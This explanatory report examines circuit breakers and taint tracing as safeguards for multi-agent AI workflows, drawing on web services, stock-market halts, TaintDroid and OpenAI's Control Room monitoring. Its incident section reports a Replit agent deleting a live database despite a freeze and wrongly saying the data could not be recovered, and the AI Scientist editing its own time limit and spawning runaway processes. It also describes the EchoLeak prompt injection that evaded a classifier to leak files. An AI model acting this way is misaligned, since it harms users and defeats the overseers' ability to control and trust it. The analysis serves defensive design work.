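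## Experience with breakers and taint tracing in deployed systems

Most of the figures so far come from short experiments. Web companies and stock exchanges have used circuit breakers for much longer, and researchers put a taint tracker on working phones in 2010. Some of what they learned applies to agents.

### Breakers in web services

Michael Nygard described the circuit breaker in *Release It!* (2007), a book about how software fails in production. In one of its cases, an airline's check-in kiosks stopped working because an unhandled database error used up connections until none were left. Every request that needed a connection then waited, as did everything that depended on those requests, whereas a breaker would have made the calls fail at once.

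Netflix built circuit breakers into Hystrix, a software library it released in 2012. According to its documentation, the library was needed because an application that depends on 30 services, each working 99.99% of the time, works only about 99.7% of the time. That means three million failures in a billion requests. Hystrix gave each service its own breaker and its own small pool of workers, so one slow service couldn't tie up capacity the others needed. By default, a breaker opened if at least 20 requests arrived within ten seconds and half of them failed.

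Netflix sent tens of billions of calls a day through those pools and reported a "dramatic improvement in uptime". It's hard to tell how much of the improvement came from the breakers, because Hystrix also added timeouts and fallback answers. In 2018 Netflix stopped developing the library and said it was moving towards limits that adapt to measured performance instead of ones engineers set in advance.

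Fallback answers don't transfer well to agents. Netflix could show everyone the same popular titles when its recommendation service failed. Similarly, the wholesaler's Writer can leave out a product description. But there is no harmless substitute for a supplier's account number, so the payment has to wait.

### When a breaker makes a failure worse

Marc Brooker, an engineer at Amazon Web Services (AWS), objects that breakers don't suit the way large systems fail. In *Will circuit breakers solve my problems?* (2022), he describes a database that stores names from A to H on one machine, I to R on a second and S to Z on a third. A conference for people called Aaron overloads only the first machine. The breaker does nothing unless it trips, and tripping it cuts off Jane and Tracy, whose names are stored on the working machines.

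Suppose a third of all calls go to the overloaded machine and fail. A breaker with Hystrix's 50% limit stays closed, while one with the 10% limit in Microsoft's library opens and blocks the two-thirds of calls that would have succeeded.

One response is to use a separate breaker for each part of a service. The caller then has to predict whether a call with particular parameters will work, and Brooker points out that callers usually know too little about the inside of a service to judge. The service could tell callers which part is overloaded, but that makes both the service and its callers more complicated.

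Agent workflows have an advantage here because taint labels give the caller some of the missing information. But the labels help only with faults that entered from a known source, so they don't reveal a number that the Writer invented.

Another reply is to let every first attempt through and have the breaker stop only retries. Brooker (2022), in *Fixing retries with token buckets and circuit breakers*, simulated this with 100 independent clients calling a service that fails at random. For comparison, he gave other clients a "token bucket", in which each successful call adds a fraction of a token and each retry uses a whole one. If a success adds a tenth of a token, clients can retry freely when failures are rare, but only about once per ten calls when failures are common.

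Without any such limit, clients that retry three times send four times the normal traffic during a complete outage, when the service can least handle it. The breaker removed that extra load, but it began to trip at about half the expected failure rate because each client estimated the failure rate from its own small sample of calls. When Brooker divided the same traffic among more clients, the breaker tripped even earlier. The token bucket instead allowed too many retries, because each client started with a full bucket and made too few calls to empty it.

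Small samples are an even bigger problem for agents, which make few calls. Suppose a tool normally fails 10% of the time and the breaker trips when at least 20% of recent calls have failed. A breaker that used only one agent's last ten calls would trip falsely in about 26% of ten-call windows. If it pooled 100 calls from all the agents, it would trip falsely in about 0.2% of windows. Pooling is difficult for web clients, which would have to find and communicate with one another, but it should be easy in a workflow where one orchestrator already handles every call.

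Stopping only retries would be a sensible rule for the Researcher's web searches, which do no harm but use up tokens when they repeat. It would not protect a payment, because the first attempt loses the money.

The breaker also needs to ignore ordinary errors. Fowler says some errors reflect normal failures, which the program should handle in its regular logic. For example, if a payment tool rejects a date in the wrong format, the Executor can correct the date and retry without halting the workflow.

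Slack uses circuit breakers in a way that is closer to quarantine. Its engineers added them to Checkpoint, the system that coordinates how the company builds, tests and releases code, because adding machines to one overloaded service had sometimes only moved the failure to another. Checkpoint can now defer or drop requests when a downstream service is performing poorly. Deferring is usually better for an agent workflow, since a purchase order, for example, is still useful after an hour's wait.

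### Halting a stock market

Stock exchanges halt trading when prices fall too far, to give traders time to think. China introduced such a rule on 1 January 2016. Trading would pause for 15 minutes if the CSI 300, an index of large companies, moved by 5%, and the market would close for the day if it moved by 7%.

The index fell through both limits on 4 January, the first trading day. It did so again on 7 January, and the market closed less than half an hour after opening. The regulator suspended the rule from the next day, saying its harm had outweighed its benefits.

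The regulator blamed a "magnet effect", in which traders who see the limit approaching sell quickly, for fear of not being able to sell later, and so push the price to the limit. China's two limits were also very close together, while the first two in the United States are 7% and 13%. US prices reached the first limit on four days in March 2020 and never reached the second. Neither episode proves much about the rules. Chinese investors had other reasons to sell in January 2016, including a weakening currency and the approaching end of a ban on sales by large shareholders.

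Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, derived the magnet effect from a mathematical model of a market in which the price becomes more volatile as it nears the limit, making a halt more likely. Evidence from real trading is mixed. Cho, Russell and colleagues (2003), in *The magnet effect of price limits*, studied shares in Taiwan, each of which had a daily price limit, and found clear acceleration towards the upper limit but only weak evidence of it towards the lower one. Abad and Pascual (2007), in *On the Magnet Effect of Price Limits*, found no such acceleration in Spain, where reaching a limit starts a short auction instead of stopping trade.

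A language model can hurry to beat a limit only if it knows about the limit. The HiveMind scheduler, for example, warns each agent when it has used 85% of its tokens, and an agent might respond by skipping checks to finish in time. An attacker who knows the limit has the same incentive as the traders to act before the breaker trips. If it trips after three suspicious payments, the attacker will move all the money in the first two.

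The pause in Shanghai also did not change why people were selling, so the selling resumed as soon as the market reopened. An agent workflow has the same problem if its half-open trial reads the poisoned page again. But workflow operators can check whether a trip was false more easily than exchanges can. The wholesaler can telephone the supplier to find out, while nobody can say for certain whether a 5% fall in share prices was a mistake.

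### Taint tracking on phones

TaintDroid, which Enck, Gilbert and colleagues released in 2010, was a version of Android that tracked private data through ordinary apps. It labelled data such as the user's location, phone number and device identifier, and copied the labels to anything an app copied or calculated from that data. When an app sent labelled data over the network, TaintDroid recorded what the data was and where it went.

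The team tested 30 popular apps with TaintDroid, which flagged 105 transmissions of private data. The researchers judged 37 of them clearly legitimate. The other 68, from 20 apps, were possible misuse. Half of the 30 apps sent the user's location to advertising servers.

TaintDroid's tracking slowed a demanding calculation by only 14%, because it could follow single instructions and attach a label to each variable. The main drawback of label tracing for agents is uncompleted tasks rather than slowdown.

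The 37 legitimate transmissions show the risk of turning a tracer into a breaker. TaintDroid was correct that private data had left the phone, but a map app has to send the user's location to show nearby streets. Because TaintDroid only reported transmissions, these flags just took up some of the researchers' time. If it had blocked every flagged transmission, about a third of the blocks would have stopped something legitimate. PACE's check against the user's request addresses the same problem in agents.

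TaintDroid also showed that one badly chosen label can cause over-tainting. The subscriber number on a phone's SIM card includes country and network codes, which Android uses as settings in many unrelated messages. When TaintDroid labelled the whole number as private, the label spread to a lot of harmless data. The remedy was to label smaller pieces. The wholesaler would similarly give the account number and the product description separate labels instead of using one label for the page.

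TaintDroid did not track implicit flows, in which the branches an app takes reveal data without copying it. For example, an app could check each digit of a phone number and write a matching digit from its own code, and the new number would carry no taint label. Researchers later built apps that evaded TaintDroid with tricks of this kind.

An app has to act deliberately to evade TaintDroid, a taint tracker for Android phones. Agents reword what they read in normal work, which can break the same kind of tracking, so a tracker built like TaintDroid would miss far more in an agent workflow than TaintDroid did on phones.

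The programming language Perl has offered taint tracking for even longer and shows how declassification can fail. In its "taint mode", a program can't use outside data in a command that affects the system until it has extracted the data with a text pattern. The programmer is supposed to write a pattern that matches only safe values, but Perl accepts any pattern, including one that matches everything. A hurried programmer can therefore remove the label without checking anything. A format check on an account number has much the same weakness.

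### What published guidance recommends for agents

OWASP's list of risks for agentic applications, published in December 2025, gives ten measures against cascading failures. Velida quotes each one in *Preventing Cascading Failures in AI Agents* and compares it with his own software.

To limit what a fault can reach, operators should isolate agents from one another, give them short-lived credentials for a single task, and check consequential actions against rules outside the model. They can help catch faults early by validating output, having people review high-risk cases, pausing when commands spread unusually fast, and comparing agents' decisions with their past behaviour. Designers should also assume that models, tools and outside services will sometimes be unavailable. Before loosening any policy, operators should replay the past week's recorded actions in an isolated copy of the system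 to see whether a cascade would follow.

The remaining two measures correspond to breakers and tracing. The first is to set quotas and put circuit breakers between the agent that plans and the agent that acts. The second is to keep tamper-evident logs with "lineage metadata for every propagated action", a record of what each action came from. The stated purposes of the logs are investigation, checking rollbacks and accountability. An operator could use them to decide what to hold during an incident only if the labels were already complete when the breaker tripped.

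According to SC Media, OWASP expects operators to recognise a cascade by three symptoms: rapid spread, effects that cross from one customer's data to another's, and feedback loops that repeat an unsafe action. A breaker could watch for all three, but none would appear in the wholesaler's case, where one false number passes once through a chain and causes one payment.

Velida needed only one line of code from Microsoft's library to add a breaker, retries and timeouts to the health-data assistant he built as a side project. His system also records which tools the agent called in each turn, but it does not link answers to the data that influenced them. If a bad result entered a saved conversation, he could see that the agent had called a tool but would have to work out for himself which later answers depended on the result.

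Velida's breaker may not work as he expects, either. He describes an outage in which three failed retries open the breaker and keep the cost to about one cent, compared with about $2 for an agent that keeps trying. These amounts are illustrative, not measured. The library's breaker would still be closed after three or four calls, because by default it needs at least 100 calls before it can open. In his example, the limit of three retries and the plain error message would keep the cost down.

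AWS's *AGENTSEC06-BP02 Implement workflow orchestration security controls* recommends a low limit on retries, with growing delays between them. After the last retry, the system should send the failed run to a quarantine path for investigation and raise an alarm. It also advises operators to restrict who can start or change a workflow, check inputs before each agent receives them, and log every step with its inputs and outputs.

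Those logs could support a trace after an incident. The quarantine covers less than the kind described in earlier sections, because it sets aside only the failed run and leaves in place any work that other agents have already based on it. It also starts only when a task fails, so it would miss a false statement that raises no error unless an input check caught it.

*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, a report by Australia's Gradient Institute, bases its recommendations on how companies manage staff, which is by limiting what employees can sign rather than trying to control what they think. It recommends sandboxes, approval gates and limits on what agents can do, such as a rule that no agent may transfer money without human approval. It also mentions mechanisms for reversing harmful actions.

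Approval gates have another weakness besides fatigue from frequent prompts. The same report warns that people who only supervise a task gradually lose the skill to do it, so after a few years an employee might not know how to check a purchase order.

None of this guidance is evidence that the measures work. AWS rates the risk of leaving out its controls as high but gives no figures on how much they reduce it. *Risk Analysis Techniques* leaves the treatment of risks outside its scope, so it discusses controls only briefly and does not test them. More than 100 researchers and practitioners contributed to the OWASP list, which shows broad agreement about what to try. The advice is mostly sensible, and the experiments support parts of it, such as putting a fixed rule before the last action.

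### What went wrong in reported incidents

In July 2025, a coding agent from Replit deleted the live database of Jason Lemkin, an investor who was using it to build an application. The database held records on more than 1,200 executives. Lemkin had told the agent that a code freeze was in force and not to change anything without permission. Cycode's *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* lists the deletion among the incidents behind OWASP's list.

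That freeze was only an instruction in the conversation. The agent still had the credentials to delete the database, and nothing outside the model checked the command, so by the definition used here there was no circuit breaker. Replit later announced that it would separate development databases from live ones, which keeps the agent from deleting a live database even if it ignores instructions.

The agent also wrote that the data could not be recovered. Lemkin tried a rollback anyway, and it worked. An operator repairing damage should therefore determine the state of the system from backups and logs, because the agent that caused the fault is an unreliable source.

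EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that the security firm Aim Labs reported in June 2025, is a better test case for taint tracing. An attacker could send an employee an email with hidden instructions. When the employee later asked Copilot about something else, Copilot could retrieve the email along with confidential files and put the files' contents into an image's address. Loading the image would send the data to the attacker without the employee clicking anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said no customers had been affected.

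Copilot had a classifier for prompt injection, but the researchers got past it by wording the instructions as if they were for the human reader. A taint label would not have depended on the wording. The email came from outside the company and the files were confidential, so a policy could have barred any answer based on both from contacting an outside address. Someone would have had to list image loading as a sink, which is easy to overlook because the agent calls no tool and only writes an answer that the user's screen displays.

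In another case from July 2025, an attacker inserted a prompt into Amazon Q, a coding assistant with more than 950,000 installations according to Cycode. The prompt contained instructions to delete users' files and cloud resources. Amazon released the altered version to users and said the malicious code failed to run only because of a syntax error. A tracer would probably have labelled the prompt as trusted because it arrived inside the product.

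*Risk Analysis Techniques* describes an agent that could change its own time limit. The AI Scientist, a 2024 system that runs machine-learning experiments and writes papers about them, had very little isolation from the computer it worked on. In one run it wrote code that kept restarting itself, and the number of processes grew until a person stepped in. In another it filled nearly a terabyte of storage. When its experiments took longer than the researchers allowed, it sometimes tried to edit the code to extend the time limit instead of making the experiments faster.

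A time limit is a simple circuit breaker, and this one was in a file the agent could write to. The wholesaler's breaker would be just as weak if the Executor could edit the vendor file. An attacker would then only need to persuade the Executor to add the new account before paying it.

These cases show how controls fail but not how often, because incidents that a breaker stops early rarely make the news. Most of the cases involve a single agent, and none shows whether an operator can quarantine one part of a workflow while the rest continues.

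### How OpenAI stops its research models

OpenAI's *Control Room* (November 2026) is one of the more detailed published accounts of a halt in regular use. It describes a central system that tracks every job in which the company's research uses a model, including training, evaluation and data processing. The system halts the model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop the job.

凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes how OpenAI's Control Room system stops a job. Monitoring models examine the reasoning and actions of the model under study. Depending on the risk, they raise an alert or pause the job directly by sending its ID to Control Room. The next time the job requests model output, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission and refuses if it doesn't. The stop can take up to 35 seconds because the system briefly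 stores recent permissions rather than checking each one afresh. OpenAI is working to make it immediate.

At the pace of the small, fast model in Modgil's live tests, an agent would take another 23 actions in 35 seconds, nearly twice as many as an average StepShield run contains. Refusing output also does not by itself stop a program that the agent has already started. The wholesaler would still need to hold a payment or deletion until it passes a check.

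Control Room stops one job at a time, which is narrower than stopping all research but wider than holding only tainted work. If one job has already passed a bad result to another, someone has to find the second job and stop it too.

If Control Room fails, or someone disables or tampers with it, the software refuses all requests from the jobs it covers until Control Room is working again. This design, called failing closed, prevents an agent or an attacker from escaping the breaker by disabling it, but it turns every outage into a false trip for all of those jobs. If Control Room worked 99.9% of the time, research would stop for about 43 minutes a month. OpenAI can accept that more easily for research than for a service with paying customers. The company says its public services have separate means of shutting a model down. The wholesaler could divide its actions in the same way, so that when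 the breaker is unavailable, payments stop but stock updates continue.

The halt is the fastest part of the response. According to TechSpot, OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting suspicious activity. If staff can't dismiss a possible breach as a false alarm within another 30 minutes, the activity has to pause. An agent could therefore keep working for up to an hour, within both limits, before the 35-second halt began. Pauses that the monitors order directly would be much quicker.

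An unresolved alarm stops the job, as in Narayanan and Nagaraj's two-stage response, so the number of false trips depends on staffing. A reviewer who needs ten minutes per alarm can clear three in half an hour, so if four false alarms arrive together, at least one job will pause. More reviewers or fewer weak alarms would prevent this.

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a series of monitors that should reduce weak alarms. Activation probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's internal state, run first. A model then reviews the activity and an agent investigates it, followed by a further automated investigation and finally a human response. This resembles StepShield's combined monitor, which worked badly because its lightweight first stage could raise an alarm by itself. OpenAI tests its monitors on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, audits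 current internal traffic, and has testers try to evade the monitors. The audits matter most for estimating false trips, since simulated attacks contain no ordinary work.

TechSpot reports estimates that monitoring at this level takes roughly 20% as much computing as the monitored models use to produce output. At that rate, a wholesaler that spends $1,000 a month on its agents would pay about $200 more, much less than it would lose from one diverted deposit of $5,000. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* holds whoever deployed an agent responsible for the outcome, so the wholesaler can't pass that loss on to its software supplier unless the two have agreed to it.
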